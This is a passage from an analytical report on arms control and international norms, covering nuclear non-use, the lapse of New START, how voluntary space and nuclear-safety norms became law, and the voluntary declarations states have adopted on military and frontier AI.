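| 2013, Syria | Nuclear strike, when a conventional one had a 70 percent chance | about 39% |
| 2013, Syria | Nuclear strike, when a conventional one had a 45 percent chance | about 51% |
| 2017, Iran | Nuclear strike killing 100,000 civilians | about 56% |
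| 2017, Iran | Nuclear strike killing two million civilians | about 48% |
| 2017, Iran | Conventional bombing killing 100,000 civilians | about 67% |

The last row is the most useful for measuring the norm. With the same death toll, support was about 11 points lower when the bomb was nuclear, so respondents objected to nuclear weapons as such, though not strongly. Nearly 60 percent said they would approve if the president chose the strike that killed two million people. In the Syrian study, people who opposed nuclear use mainly feared setting a precedent that other states might follow against the United States or its allies. That concern is closer to Paul's tradition than to a taboo.

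Later studies show that the answers depend heavily on how researchers put the question. In *The Stopping Power of Norms* (2020), Charli Carpenter and Alexander Montgomery repeated the conventional version of the Iran experiment and added questions about law and ethics. They concluded that most Americans think it wrong to target civilians, and that a majority would probably oppose the bombing in a realistic debate. Lisa Koch and Matthew Wells found in *Still Taboo?* (2021) that vivid information about what nuclear weapons do to people lowered support. But in *Kettles of Hawks* (2022), Janina Dill, Sagan and Valentino found considerable support for nuclear strikes in the United States, Britain, France and Israel.

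These experiments are limited evidence against Tannenwald's argument, since she mainly explains how officials behave, and people answering a questionnaire bear no responsibility for the result. But they undermine the idea that public revulsion would stop a president who wanted to use the bomb. Half the country might support a leader who argued for nuclear use in a costly war.

### The five-power statement and the Russian threats

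On 3 January 2022 China, France, Russia, Britain and the United States jointly affirmed that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". They added that nuclear weapons should serve to defend, deter aggression and prevent war. On 24 February, as Russian troops invaded Ukraine, President Putin warned that any country that interfered would face consequences greater than any in its history. Three days later he ordered Russia's deterrent forces onto special alert.

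Russia's nuclear threats did not breach the norm against using nuclear weapons, and the five-power statement of January did not explicitly forbid threats. Russian officials could even say they were deterring NATO, as the statement allowed. But the statement referred to deterring aggression, and Russia was using its arsenal to shield its own invasion. The statement appears to have done little to restrain nuclear threats.

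Russian excuses have also moved in a worrying direction. In September 2022 Putin remarked that the United States had set a precedent by bombing Hiroshima and Nagasaki. In 2024 Russia rewrote the conditions under which it might use nuclear weapons, as Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026) describe in *Russian nuclear weapons, 2026*. The 2020 version allowed a nuclear response to a conventional attack only when "the very existence of the state" was in danger. The new version allows one when a conventional attack on Russia or Belarus critically threatens their sovereignty or territorial integrity, and also mentions a massive launch of aircraft, missiles or drones across the border. Russia therefore still treats nuclear use as needing an exceptional reason, but it has widened the exception. Kristensen and colleagues do not know whether Russian war plans have changed, and have seen no sign that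 Russia normally keeps warheads mounted on its shorter-range weapons.

Other states, including Russia's partners, responded unusually strongly to its nuclear threats. In November 2022 Xi Jinping publicly opposed the use or threat of nuclear weapons in Europe. Later that month the G20 leaders' declaration, which Russia's delegation accepted, called both "inadmissible". The reaction of China and others probably made Putin expect worse consequences if he broke the norm against nuclear use. But Russia's restraint does not prove that the norm held him back, because the United States had also privately warned Moscow of catastrophic consequences, and Ukrainian troops spread along a long front made poor nuclear targets.

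Leaders still repeat the formula that a nuclear war cannot be won, despite nuclear threats. Reagan and Gorbachev agreed on it in 1985 (Croucher, *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration*, 2026). Xi, Putin and Trump repeated it in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026 and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks (Xinhua, *Full text*, 2026). They set no timetable, and Putin said the declaration would not force any country to comply (The Korea Times, *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*, 2026). The next day, the Russian newspaper Kommersant quoted the deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, as seeing no grounds for formal talks on nuclear arms control. Repeating the formula makes it harder for any of these leaders to argue openly that a nuclear war could be won, but they can repeat it without giving anything up, so it is weak evidence of restraint.

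### The New START ceilings after February 2026

No treaty binding the nuclear powers has ever backed the non-use norm. New START, signed in 2010, is the reverse case, a binding limit whose legal basis has ended. It capped American and Russian long-range forces at 1,550 deployed warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers each. Russia suspended its participation in February 2023, ending inspections and data exchanges, but said it would keep to the limits, according to Defense News' *Russia will uphold nuclear weapons limits of expired treaty, foreign minister says* (2026).

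In September 2025 Putin offered to observe New START's ceilings for a year after the treaty expired if Washington did the same. Trump called it a "good idea", but the United States had sent no formal answer when the treaty ended on 5 February 2026, according to *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty* (Liang, 2026). American officials then rejected the offer and called the treaty a bad deal. On 11 February the Russian foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, told parliament that Russia would keep to the limits "only as long as the United States does not exceed" them, and added that Washington seemed in no hurry to do so.

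The United States objected to the limits themselves. Undersecretary of State Thomas DiNanno complained that they left out Russia's short-range weapons and did nothing about China's growing arsenal. Schneider (2026), in *No Extension of the New START Treaty?*, defends the decision, arguing that Russia had stopped implementing the treaty in 2023, so the United States would in effect have bound only itself. Lavikainen (2026), in *Expiration of New START*, is also suspicious of the Russian offer. Yet China urged Washington to respond positively to Moscow.

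Neither side is known to have gone far beyond the ceilings since then. In its last declaration, from September 2022, Russia reported 1,549 deployed warheads, one below the limit. Kristensen and colleagues think it has probably stayed below, but they estimate that Russian missiles alone carry 1,596 warheads. Outside estimates are therefore too uncertain to detect a small breach. American officials concluded that Russia made no large increase in 2024 but may have slightly exceeded the limit for part of that year. Russia could raise its deployed arsenal by up to 60 percent. Loading bombers would take hours or days, filling submarines months, and refitting land-based missiles several years.

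The United States has prepared to deploy more nuclear weapons. Semafor's *US weighs expanding its nuclear weapons arsenal* (2026) reported, within days of New START's expiry, that the navy had begun putting more missiles on some submarines. This could stay within the treaty's ceiling of 700 deployed launchers, since the United States had declared 662 in 2023. The air force told TWZ, for *USAF Ready To Make All B-52s Nuclear-Capable, Load ICBMs With Multiple Warheads*, that if ordered it could put extra warheads on its 400 land-based missiles, which carry one each, and make 30 conventional bombers nuclear-capable again. In July 2026 Russia's envoy in Geneva, Gennady Gatilov, acknowledged that Washington had not announced an increase in warheads but complained that it was ready to use its reserves, according to the Russian state outlet Vesti. Sputnik's *CSTO Regret That Russia's Idea to Keep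 Status Quo of New START* (2026) reported that by November Russia and its military allies were expressing regret that the Russian proposal to preserve the treaty's status quo had not been carried out.

Calling this the erosion of a non-binding norm would be misleading, because a norm needs a shared expectation and Washington never accepted the treaty's ceilings once they stopped being law. Russia has made a conditional promise to observe them, and the American arsenal has so far stayed at roughly the same level. Habit and planning explain much of this. The Federation of American Scientists points out in *The Aftermath* that both governments designed their new missiles and submarines on the assumption that neither would exceed the treaty's limits. It expects mutual distrust to replace that assumption now that there is no agreement.

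The promise also depends on information that neither side still provides. Lavrov's condition requires Moscow to know how many warheads the United States deploys, but the treaty's declarations have stopped, and the public has lost that source too (Kristensen and Korda 2026, *World nuclear forces*). Satellite images can be used to count silos and submarines, but they do not show how many warheads each missile carries. Either government could therefore exceed the limit undetected, or wrongly conclude that the other had.

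### Whether law lasts longer

Many lawyers would expect non-binding norms to erode faster than treaties because states can leave them more easily. The sudden end of the first test moratorium in 1961 and the fate of the 1991 pledges support this view.

The United States and the Soviet Union signed the treaty on intermediate-range nuclear forces in 1987, banning all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. They destroyed nearly 2,700 missiles under close inspection, but the treaty's inspections ended in 2001. In 2014 the Obama administration accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile, the 9M729. Russia denied it and accused the United States of breaches. In February 2019 the Trump administration gave six months' notice of withdrawal, and the treaty ended on 2 August. The United States tested a missile of a formerly banned range 16 days later. According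 to Kristensen and colleagues, debris found in Ukraine in early 2026 confirmed that Russia has fired the 9M729 there.

The norm did not survive, even though Russia denied the breach throughout, which would normally suggest that it would. It failed because the treaty was a bargain in which two states each gave up missiles on condition that the other did. Once Washington believed that Moscow was cheating, Russian denials gave it no reason to go on. The United States also wanted the banned missiles for use against China, which had never been a party. A denial may protect a norm that many states uphold for their own reasons, but it can do little for a reciprocal limit between rivals.

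Russia then announced a voluntary moratorium on deploying such missiles, as long as the United States did not deploy them in the same regions. NATO dismissed it because its members believed Russia had already deployed the 9M729. In August 2025 Russia declared that it no longer considered itself bound. The moratorium lasted about six years, compared with 31 for the treaty, but it began after the trust that supported the treaty had gone, so comparing the two reveals little about the effect of legal form.

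States have left other treaties in much the same way. The United States left the treaty limiting missile defences in 2002, after 30 years. In 2025 Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland gave notice that they were leaving the convention banning anti-personnel mines, openly arguing that the threat from Russia meant they could no longer accept the ban. Meanwhile, the five oldest nuclear powers have halted nuclear tests for three decades without a treaty in force, though they have signed one that supports the halt.

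Nobody can say how much longer a legal rule lasts than a voluntary one, because there are so few cases and states choose which promises to make binding. Some treaties, however, require notice of withdrawal and also give their parties inspections and data that show whether the others are complying. States could build the same provisions into a non-binding arrangement, but neither Russia's offer on New START nor its missile moratorium included an agreed way to check compliance.

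## When voluntary norms became binding law, and when they did not

Diplomats often defend voluntary norms as a first step towards binding law, and a few have led to it. Two UN resolutions of 1963 became the core of a space treaty, and guidelines on nuclear accidents became conventions within months of the Chernobyl disaster. Other efforts, including a European code for space and several proposals for a cyber treaty, produced no binding rules.

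### Three routes to binding force

A norm can become binding through a treaty, customary law or national law. A treaty binds only the states that join it, and only once enough of them have joined. Negotiators set that threshold, and a high one can keep a treaty from taking effect. The 1986 convention on notice of nuclear accidents needed three states, and the Outer Space Treaty needed five, including the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain. The test-ban treaty needs all of 44 named states and is still not in force.

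Customary law can form without a signed treaty, through a general practice that states accept as law. Sputnik flew over many countries in 1957 without their consent, and their governments did not object. By 1959 a UN committee thought that such flights might have begun to establish a rule that space is open to all, according to *The Evolution of the Outer Space Treaty* by two NASA lawyers, Dembling and Arons (1967).

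Custom is harder to establish where states act in secret. Mačák, in *From Cyber Norms to Cyber Rules*, points out that governments hide most of their cyber operations and seldom state what they think the law requires, so evidence of both their practice and their legal views is scarce. More than 50 governments commented on a draft of the Tallinn Manual 2.0, in which independent experts set out 154 rules for cyber operations. But they commented in private, so their comments cannot serve as evidence of custom.

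A government can also write an international norm into its own law, which then binds companies and sometimes public agencies. It can do this without waiting for other states, and it can punish breaches with fines or by refusing licences. But it can repeal the rule on its own, and unless a treaty covers the same conduct, other states have no legal right to object.

### From two UN resolutions to the Outer Space Treaty

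Between 1959 and 1962 Western governments proposed several bans on nuclear weapons in space. The Soviet Union refused to discuss space separately from American missile bases abroad. It dropped that condition after the partial test ban of August 1963, according to the U.S. Department of State's *Treaty on Principles Governing the Activities of States*. On 17 October the UN General Assembly unanimously called on states not to put weapons of mass destruction into orbit. The United States supported the resolution even though it had no means of verification, because American officials thought their tracking systems could detect launches and objects in orbit. On 13 December the Assembly adopted a broader declaration that space was free for all to explore and that no state could claim territory there.

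Neither resolution was binding. Dembling and Arons thought the December declaration was evidence of customary law, but politicians wanted something firmer before anyone reached the Moon. In February 1966 a Soviet spacecraft made the first soft landing there. According to Buono's *The Province of All Mankind*, a history of American space diplomacy, State Department lawyers worried that astronauts might land before governments had agreed to ban territorial claims. President Johnson proposed a treaty on 7 May, and the United States and the Soviet Union both submitted drafts on 16 June. The General Assembly endorsed the final text that December. Governments signed it on 27 January 1967, and it took effect on 10 October.

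The negotiation was quick partly because much of the text already existed. Articles I to III largely restate the first four paragraphs of the December declaration. The provision on nuclear weapons changed mainly in its verb. The Assembly had called on states to "refrain from" placing them in orbit, and in Article IV the parties "undertake not to" do so. The treaty also added a ban on military bases, weapons tests and manoeuvres on the Moon, and a right to visit other states' stations there.

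The Americans had wanted a treaty limited to the Moon and other celestial bodies, but accepted the Soviet proposal to cover all of space. They had also wanted access to foreign stations on the Moon at any time, but settled for visits "on a basis of reciprocity" with advance notice. In return, the Soviet Union dropped its demand that any country hosting one state's satellite-tracking station offer the same facilities to other states. At Brazil's request, negotiators moved a clause on exploring space for the benefit of all countries from the preamble into Article I. The US Senate Foreign Relations Committee then recorded its view that the clause left the United States free to decide how to share the benefits.

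Sceptics argue that the superpowers gave up a weapon neither of them needed, since Earth-based missiles could deliver nuclear warheads more cheaply and efficiently. The Soviet Union did want a related weapon, however, and two days before signing the treaty it successfully tested a system designed to send a warhead into orbit and bring it down before it completed a full orbit. The American government accepted later that year that such tests did not breach the treaty, so the ban did not cover the one orbital weapon that a party was building.

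### Chernobyl and the conventions on nuclear accidents

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) failed in the 1960s to produce an agreement on emergency assistance. Its members took up the question again after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in the United States. *International Nuclear Law in the Post-Chernobyl Period* (OECD Nuclear Energy Agency and IAEA, 2006) reports that they expected a treaty to take time, so they decided to first write advisory guidelines that negotiators could use later. Governments have rarely planned so explicitly for a voluntary text to become law.

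The agency published guidelines on assistance in January 1984 and on notice of accidents in January 1985. Soviet and American experts helped draft the second set. Nothing more happened until 26 April 1986, when a reactor exploded at Chernobyl in Soviet Ukraine. Moscow made no public announcement until the evening of 28 April, after a Swedish nuclear plant had detected the fallout.

On 21 May the agency's board ordered work on two conventions. Experts from 62 states drafted them between 21 July and 15 August, according to the IAEA's *Measures to Strengthen International Co-operation in Nuclear Safety and Radiological Protection* (1986). The agency's members adopted both texts in late September. The notification convention took effect on 27 October and the assistance convention the following February. Negotiators acknowledged the earlier guidelines in the preamble to the IAEA's *Convention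 on Assistance in the Case of a Nuclear Accident* (1986).

The table compares the IAEA's *Guidelines on Reportable Events, Integrated Planning and Information Exchange* (1985) with its *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (1986).

| | 1985 guidelines | 1986 convention |
|---|---|---|
| Strength | Neighbouring states "may wish to consider" making arrangements | The state where the accident happens "shall" give notice "forthwith" |
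| Who receives notice | Neighbouring states | Every state that the accident may physically affect, and the IAEA |
| Which accidents | Actual or possible releases across a border that "could be of radiological safety significance" | The same test, in almost the same words |
| Use of the information | Recipients should keep it confidential | Recipients may use it freely unless the sender gives it in confidence |
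| Accidents with nuclear weapons | No mention | States "may" report them |

The 1986 Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident gave countries downwind of a reactor a legal right to prompt warning. It also gave governments with nuclear industries a way to restore confidence in nuclear power with few new obligations, because they must report accidents but need not make their reactors safer. A state can opt out of having disputes decided by arbitrators or the International Court of Justice. The first five nuclear powers kept weapons accidents out of the mandatory reporting requirement and then promised to report them voluntarily, so reporting those accidents remained a non-binding norm.

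Norms on reactor safety itself became binding later and less fully, with states adopting a convention only in 1994. Lawyers call it an "incentive convention" because it is binding in form but combines firm duties with softer ones. A publication by the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency and the IAEA includes the lawyer Norbert Pelzer's assessment that states would accept no other kind of treaty on nuclear safety.

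### Debris rules in national law

Private companies own most working satellites, so rules for companies can cover much of the traffic in orbit. Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty requires each state to authorise and supervise its companies' activities in space, and Article VII makes the launching state liable for damage its space objects cause to others. A government that accepted the voluntary debris guidelines therefore already had reason to license operators, and could add the guidelines to its licence conditions.

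France passed a law on space operations on 3 June 2008. A technical regulation of March 2011 then made debris limits a condition of authorisation, including the 25-year limit for low orbit. An operator that launches without authorisation faces a fine of up to €200,000. The French state also guarantees damages above a fixed ceiling, which makes a launch easier to insure.

In the United States, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) licenses satellites' use of radio frequencies. It has required operators to submit debris plans since the mid-2000s, with 25 years as the usual benchmark for how long a satellite may stay in orbit after its mission ends. On 29 September 2022 it voted to cut the limit to five years, starting with satellites launched two years later. The rule also covers foreign companies that want to serve American customers, but not the American government's satellites, which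 the FCC does not license. It affected SpaceX less than operators in higher orbits, because most SpaceX satellites fly low enough to fall out of orbit within about five years anyway.

National regulators can also punish breaches, whereas no body enforces the international guidelines. The television company Dish had promised the FCC that it would raise an old satellite, EchoStar-7, about 300 kilometres above geostationary orbit, but the satellite ran short of fuel and reached only about 122 kilometres above it. In October 2023 Dish admitted liability and agreed to pay $150,000, the FCC's first penalty over space debris. The sum was trivial for a company of that size, but the case showed operators that the FCC could enforce their debris plans.

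### Proposals that did not become law

The European Union published a draft code of conduct for space in December 2008. States that accepted it would have refrained from damaging satellites, with exceptions such as safety and self-defence, and would have followed the debris guidelines. The EU wrote the text mostly by itself and consulted others later. In January 2012 the United States endorsed the idea of a code but said it would not accept one that constrained its national security activities in space. When about a hundred states met in New York in July 2015, Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa insisted on a UN mandate for the negotiations, and some states objected to the reference to self-defence. The talks ended without agreement, so the code never became even a voluntary norm.

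Proposals for a cyber treaty failed at a later stage, since states had accepted voluntary norms but not binding ones. France suggested an international charter for the internet in 1996. Russia, China and several Central Asian states submitted draft codes of conduct to the UN in 2011 and 2015. Western governments objected that these drafts would legitimise censorship, because they included duties to cooperate against "extremism" and "separatism". In 2017 Microsoft called for a "Digital Geneva Convention" to protect civilians from state hacking, but states did not adopt one. States did adopt a UN convention on cybercrime in December 2024, and more than 70 signed it in Hanoi the following October. It requires governments to criminalise hacking and share evidence, but does not limit their own military operations.

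Mačák (2019), in *On the Shelf, but Close at Hand*, gives several reasons for the failure. No single event has shocked governments into negotiating, the technology changes too quickly for their interests to settle, and outsiders struggle to verify compliance. The main obstacle in his view is a "glass house" dilemma. The states best equipped to attack networks also depend on them most, so they want loose rules for their own operations and strict ones for everyone else's. Britain holds that sovereignty does not by itself bar cyber operations, yet in October 2018 it accused Russian military intelligence of a "flagrant violation of international law" without naming the rule violated.

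Two years earlier Mačák had been more hopeful. He argued that the current cyber norms could be an intermediate stage toward binding law, as the IAEA's guidelines had been, and that states should publish their legal views, then make bilateral agreements, then negotiate wider treaties. His other precedent was Antarctica, where states adopted voluntary conservation measures in the 1960s and 1970s and a binding environmental protocol in 1991. These cases show that voluntary norms can lead to law, but not how often they do, because he chose cases that had ended in law. The Antarctic measures were also adopted under a treaty that had bound the main states since 1961, and no such treaty governs state hacking.

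The Hague Code of Conduct against Ballistic Missile Proliferation dates from November 2002. More than 140 governments have accepted it, promising to show restraint in developing missiles, report on their programmes each year and give notice of launches. China, Iran, Israel, North Korea and Pakistan have stayed out. The subscribers have never turned the code into a treaty, and most of them have no long-range missiles to report. But states that need notice of each other's launches can make it binding. The United States and the Soviet Union each had reason to fear that the other might mistake a test for an attack, and in 1988 they agreed to warn each other of launches of their long-range missiles. When Russia suspended New START in 2023, it said it would keep giving these warnings.

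### What separates the successes from the failures

| Case | A shock | Few decisive states | A capability that was mature or not needed | Conduct that outsiders can check | A ready text | Domestic regulators | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outer Space Treaty | No, but a race to the Moon | Yes, two | Yes | Partly | Yes | No | Treaty, 1967 |
| Nuclear accident conventions | Yes, Chernobyl | No | Yes, reporting cost little | Yes, fallout crosses borders | Yes | Yes | Treaties, 1986 |
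| Debris rules | Partly, the Chinese test of 2007 | Yes, each state acts alone | Yes | Mostly | Yes | Yes | National law |
| EU space code | Partly, the same test | No | No | Mostly | Yes, but the EU's own | No | No agreement |
| Cyber treaty | No single one | Yes, but they disagree | No | Poorly | Yes, rival ones | Only for defence | Voluntary norms |
| Hague missile code | No | No | No | Yes, launches are visible | Yes | No | Voluntary code |

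The only condition that matches all six outcomes is whether the leading states could accept the rule without giving up a capability they still wanted. They could in the three successes, but in the other three cases at least one major power would have had to limit something it was using or developing. This fits the argument of Downs and colleagues that states mostly make agreements that require little of them.

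Other conditions seem to help without being enough. Every case had a draft to work from, so having one cannot explain why only some norms became law, though it probably explains how experts could finish the Chernobyl conventions in under four weeks. The Hague code has not become law even though outsiders can see missile launches. A shock appears to affect how quickly norms become binding. States spent nearly six years after Three Mile Island on guidelines, then made them binding within five months of Chernobyl. Russia's 2021 anti-satellite test was also a shock, but it led only to a voluntary pledge because China and Russia had not given up the weapon.

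Six cases are weak evidence for any general rule. If each condition were as likely to be present as absent, a given condition would match all six outcomes by chance one time in 64, and at least one of the six conditions would do so about 9 percent of the time. Anyone filling in such a table also knows the outcomes beforehand, and may conclude too readily that a state did not need whatever it agreed to give up. A better test would use documents written before each negotiation to judge whether the military wanted the capability.

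States willing to give up a weapon can also make a treaty without the unwilling ones. The 1997 ban on anti-personnel mines was made this way, but the United States, Russia and China never joined it.

### Whether binding force adds restraint

Environmental agreements provide some of the best evidence on what difference legal form makes, because governments have often made both binding and voluntary promises about the same pollutant. *The Implementation and Effectiveness of International Environmental Commitments* (1998), edited by David Victor, Kal Raustiala and Eugene Skolnikoff, found that states mostly complied with binding commitments, partly because they promised only what they were confident they could deliver. It also found that voluntary commitments were often more ambitious and sometimes changed behaviour more. In 1988, for example, European governments signed a binding protocol that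 froze nitrogen oxide emissions, and twelve of them also pledged voluntarily to cut theirs by 30 percent.

The North Sea is the strongest example in the book. Treaties from the 1970s had done little to reduce pollution there, partly because governments had to agree unanimously on each measure. In 1987 environment ministers made a voluntary pledge to halve the amounts of nutrients and toxic substances entering the sea by 1995. Many countries missed the target for nitrogen, but they made large cuts in other pollutants, and European law later made some of the measures binding. A modest treaty would have achieved less, even with perfect compliance. But the ministers met regularly to compare progress, and voters in rich democracies were pressing them to act, advantages that military rivals seldom have.

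The legal duty to give notice under the notification convention may fail where evidence is disputed. In autumn 2017 monitoring stations across Europe detected radioactive ruthenium. Olivier Masson and colleagues concluded in a 2019 paper that it came from a large undeclared release, most likely in the southern Urals, where Russia's Mayak plant reprocesses nuclear fuel. Russia denied that there had been an accident. The amounts reaching other countries were too small to harm health, so Russia could also have argued that the duty did not apply.

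### The ban on nuclear weapons in orbit since 2024

In February 2024 the United States disclosed that Russia was developing a new anti-satellite weapon, and officials later said it would carry a nuclear device in orbit. They linked the programme to Cosmos 2553, a satellite Russia had launched in February 2022 into an unusually high-radiation orbit. Russia said the satellite was testing electronics. President Putin said Russia opposed putting nuclear weapons in space, and American officials said at the time that Russia had not yet done so.

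Nuclear weapons in orbit are still poorly suited to attacking cities, but using them against satellites has become more plausible. In July 1962 an American nuclear test about 400 kilometres up damaged several of the few satellites then in orbit. Ukraine's army relies on SpaceX's Starlink satellites, which Russia could not destroy one at a time, but a nuclear explosion in orbit could disable a large part of the fleet. The superpowers accepted the ban on orbiting nuclear weapons in 1967, when they had little use for them, and it may now have to restrain a state that wants one.

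The Outer Space Treaty gives states few ways to check compliance. They may visit each other's stations on the Moon but have no right to inspect satellites in orbit. Tracking stations can follow the Russian satellite Cosmos 2553 but cannot detect what it carries. Article IV forbids placing a nuclear weapon in orbit but not designing or building one on the ground, so Russia's alleged programme would be legal until launch.

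On 24 April 2024 the United States and Japan asked the Security Council to reaffirm the existing ban on placing nuclear weapons in orbit and to call on states not to develop nuclear weapons for use there. Thirteen members voted in favour, China abstained and Russia vetoed the resolution. Russia said it wanted a ban on all weapons in space, and its own draft the next month failed with seven votes on each side. The text Russia vetoed mostly repeated its existing legal duties, although Russia denied any intention of breaking them.

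Legal form still makes some difference. Khrushchev could end the first test moratorium with a speech, but Russia would have to give a year's written notice to withdraw lawfully from the treaty. If it put a weapon in orbit without withdrawing, injured states could respond with countermeasures that they may not use against a breach of a voluntary pledge. Whether these consequences would deter Russia in a war is uncertain. The United States evidently did not think the binding rule was enough, since it tried to extend the rule with a political call to stop developing the weapon.

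## The norms states have already accepted for AI, and how they have behaved

Governments have written rules for AI faster than they did for space or nuclear testing, and almost all of the AI rules are voluntary. The main treaty on AI, which the Council of Europe opened for signature in 2024, does not cover national defence. Since February 2023, states have accepted about a dozen non-binding texts on military AI and frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time). Most of these texts set positive norms, under which states should develop and use AI carefully. None limits which systems a state may possess, and outsiders could detect breaches of very few of them.

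### Good practice for military AI

In February 2023, at a summit in The Hague, the United States published a Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy. That November it issued a revised version for other states to endorse. *U.S. endorses responsible AI measures for global militaries* (Vergun, 2023) gives 47 endorsing states that month, and *State Department Hosts Inaugural Plenary Meeting on Responsible Military Use of AI* (Akin Gump, 2024) gives 54 for the following March. The endorsing states include Britain, France, Israel, Japan and Ukraine, but not China or Russia.

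The declaration contains ten measures. Senior officials should oversee high-consequence uses of AI, such as weapons. Armed forces should test systems rigorously throughout their life, train the people who use them, and be able to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. They should also use AI "within a responsible human chain of command and control", according to the text in the Lieber Institute's *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*.

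Most of the first endorsers had little to change. The Pentagon had adopted principles for ethical AI in 2020 and had reissued its directive on autonomous weapons a month before the Hague summit, and NATO's members had agreed on similar principles in 2021. The February version also had a firmer clause, on keeping humans in control of nuclear weapons decisions, but American officials left it out of the November version. In August 2023, between the two versions, the Pentagon announced a plan to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems within two years, which was compatible with both.

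The Hague summit was the first of three on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), a series that the Netherlands and South Korea started. *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026), from the Singapore research institute RSIS, reports that more than 50 countries endorsed the 2023 text, including the United States and China. More than 60 endorsed the 2024 text in Seoul, but China did not. At the third summit, in A Coruña, Spain, on 4 and 5 February 2026, the United States and China both refused to sign. Only 35 of the 85 states attending signed on the day (Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military*). The Spanish Foreign Ministry's *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) now lists 45 states, including Britain, France and Pakistan, which have nuclear weapons. Russia, India and Israel are not on the list either.

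The 2026 REAIM document requires so little that its content can hardly explain the refusals. It invites states to assess risks before deployment, keep audit trails and make sure that AI supports human judgement instead of replacing it. States should share information about their policies only "where consistent with national security", and may explore visits to each other's facilities on the same condition. The document mentions artificial superintelligence as something that could outpace testing methods, but it rules out no capability. RSIS points instead to Washington's worsening relations with Beijing and Europe. If that is right, states may refuse even a norm that requires almost nothing of them when they are quarrelling with its sponsors.

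The Netherlands and South Korea also took the subject to the UN General Assembly. Resolution 79/239, adopted in December 2024 with Russia and North Korea voting against, affirmed that international law applies to military AI at every stage of its life cycle and asked the Secretary-General to collect governments' views. In 2025 the Assembly adopted resolution 80/58, which called for three days of informal exchanges in Geneva in June 2026. Both resolutions mainly restate existing law and set up further discussion, so a state could hardly breach them.

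### Human control over nuclear weapons

On 16 November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima. Both governments then reported that the two leaders had affirmed the need for humans to control any decision to use nuclear weapons. They signed no joint document, and Biden left office two months later.

This commitment comes closer to a prohibition than any other in this field. It rules out only one use of AI, which is letting a machine make the decision to launch, and leaves a great deal open. Suppose software detects what looks like an incoming attack, ranks the possible responses and gives a president six minutes to choose. Both governments could say they had kept their word because a human still made the decision, even though the president relied on a machine for nearly everything that went into it.

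Outsiders could not detect a breach of the Lima statement, because the evidence would be in the software and procedures of secret command posts. The statement also probably did not change either side's plans. The United States had already promised in its 2022 nuclear policy review to keep a human involved in all actions critical to decisions to use nuclear weapons, a broader commitment than the one in Lima. Neither government was known to be planning an automated launch. The statement was newer for China, which had said less in public about its procedures.

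Nuclear-armed states have since avoided putting the principle into wider texts. The 2024 Seoul document included it, but the A Coruña document does not, even though an expert commission had recommended a binding agreement on it. In 2025 the General Assembly passed resolution 80/23, on the risks of combining AI with nuclear weapons. According to RSIS, every nuclear-armed state voted against it or abstained, including the two that had made the Lima statement a year earlier. The votes suggest that these governments prefer a promise whose wording and interpretation they control. They do not show that either of the two has changed its mind, because a state can dislike a resolution and still accept the principle.

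### Summit declarations on frontier AI

Britain held the first summit on the safety of frontier AI at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union agreed that frontier AI models could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm. They promised to identify the risks together and develop national policies on them, but no state promised to refrain from anything.

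The next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, produced something closer to a testable promise. Ministers from 27 countries and the EU, but not China, agreed to work on shared thresholds, the levels of capability or risk at which a model would be too dangerous without safeguards. They planned to have proposals ready before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The Paris statement contained no thresholds. About 60 countries signed it, including China, but the United States and Britain did not. The American vice-president, JD Vance, warned there against excessive regulation, while the British government said the text was not clear enough on global governance and national security.

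The United States rejoined the signatories in New Delhi in February 2026. Daily Sabah (2026) reported that 86 countries, including both superpowers, endorsed a declaration in favour of secure and trustworthy AI that contained no concrete commitments. The number of signatories has roughly tripled since Bletchley, partly because more countries were invited, while the declarations have become less substantive.

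States carried out some of what they promised at Bletchley. An international panel led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio published a full report on AI safety in January 2025 and another in February 2026. Britain and the United States set up institutes to test models, and several other countries followed. The British institute has since replaced "safety" in its name with "security", and the American one has also dropped "safety", but both still exist. These are the easiest norms to check, because anyone can see whether a report has appeared or an institute has opened.

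| Text | Who accepted it | What it limits | Could outsiders see a breach? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political Declaration on military AI, 2023 | 54 states by March 2024, with the United States but without China and Russia | Nothing outright; good practice in development, testing and use | Rarely, since tests and oversight are secret |
| REAIM texts, 2023, 2024 and 2026 | More than 50 states, then more than 60, then 45 | Nothing outright; good practice in development, testing and use | Rarely |
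| General Assembly resolutions 79/239 and 80/58 | Large majorities of UN members | Nothing beyond existing law | Only breaches of that law |
| US–Chinese statement, November 2024 | United States and China | One use: letting AI decide on nuclear weapons | No |
| Frontier AI declarations, 2023 to 2026 | 28 countries at first, 86 in New Delhi | Nothing; cooperation on research and testing | Only for dated tasks, such as a report |

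### What outsiders know about compliance

There is very little evidence on whether armed forces follow these norms. The best-known case concerns Israel, which endorsed the American declaration. In April 2024 the Israeli magazine +972, citing six intelligence officers, reported that the army had used a system called Lavender to mark tens of thousands of people in Gaza as suspected militants. It said officers often spent about 20 seconds on a name before approving a strike. The army denied that it used AI to identify militants and said that analysts checked every target. If the officers are right, the practice is hard to reconcile with the declaration's measures on care and oversight. But their testimony is anonymous, and no outside body has had access to the system or its records.

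The Straits Times' *US and Russia to oppose talks on limiting autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that armies have used semi-autonomous weapons with AI assistance in Ukraine, Sudan and the Middle East, and mentions media accounts of early use of fully autonomous systems in Ukraine. Ukraine has endorsed both the American declaration and the A Coruña text. Neither forbids autonomous weapons, so even a fully autonomous attack would not by itself be a breach. To identify a breach, one would need to know how the army had tested the weapon and who had approved it.

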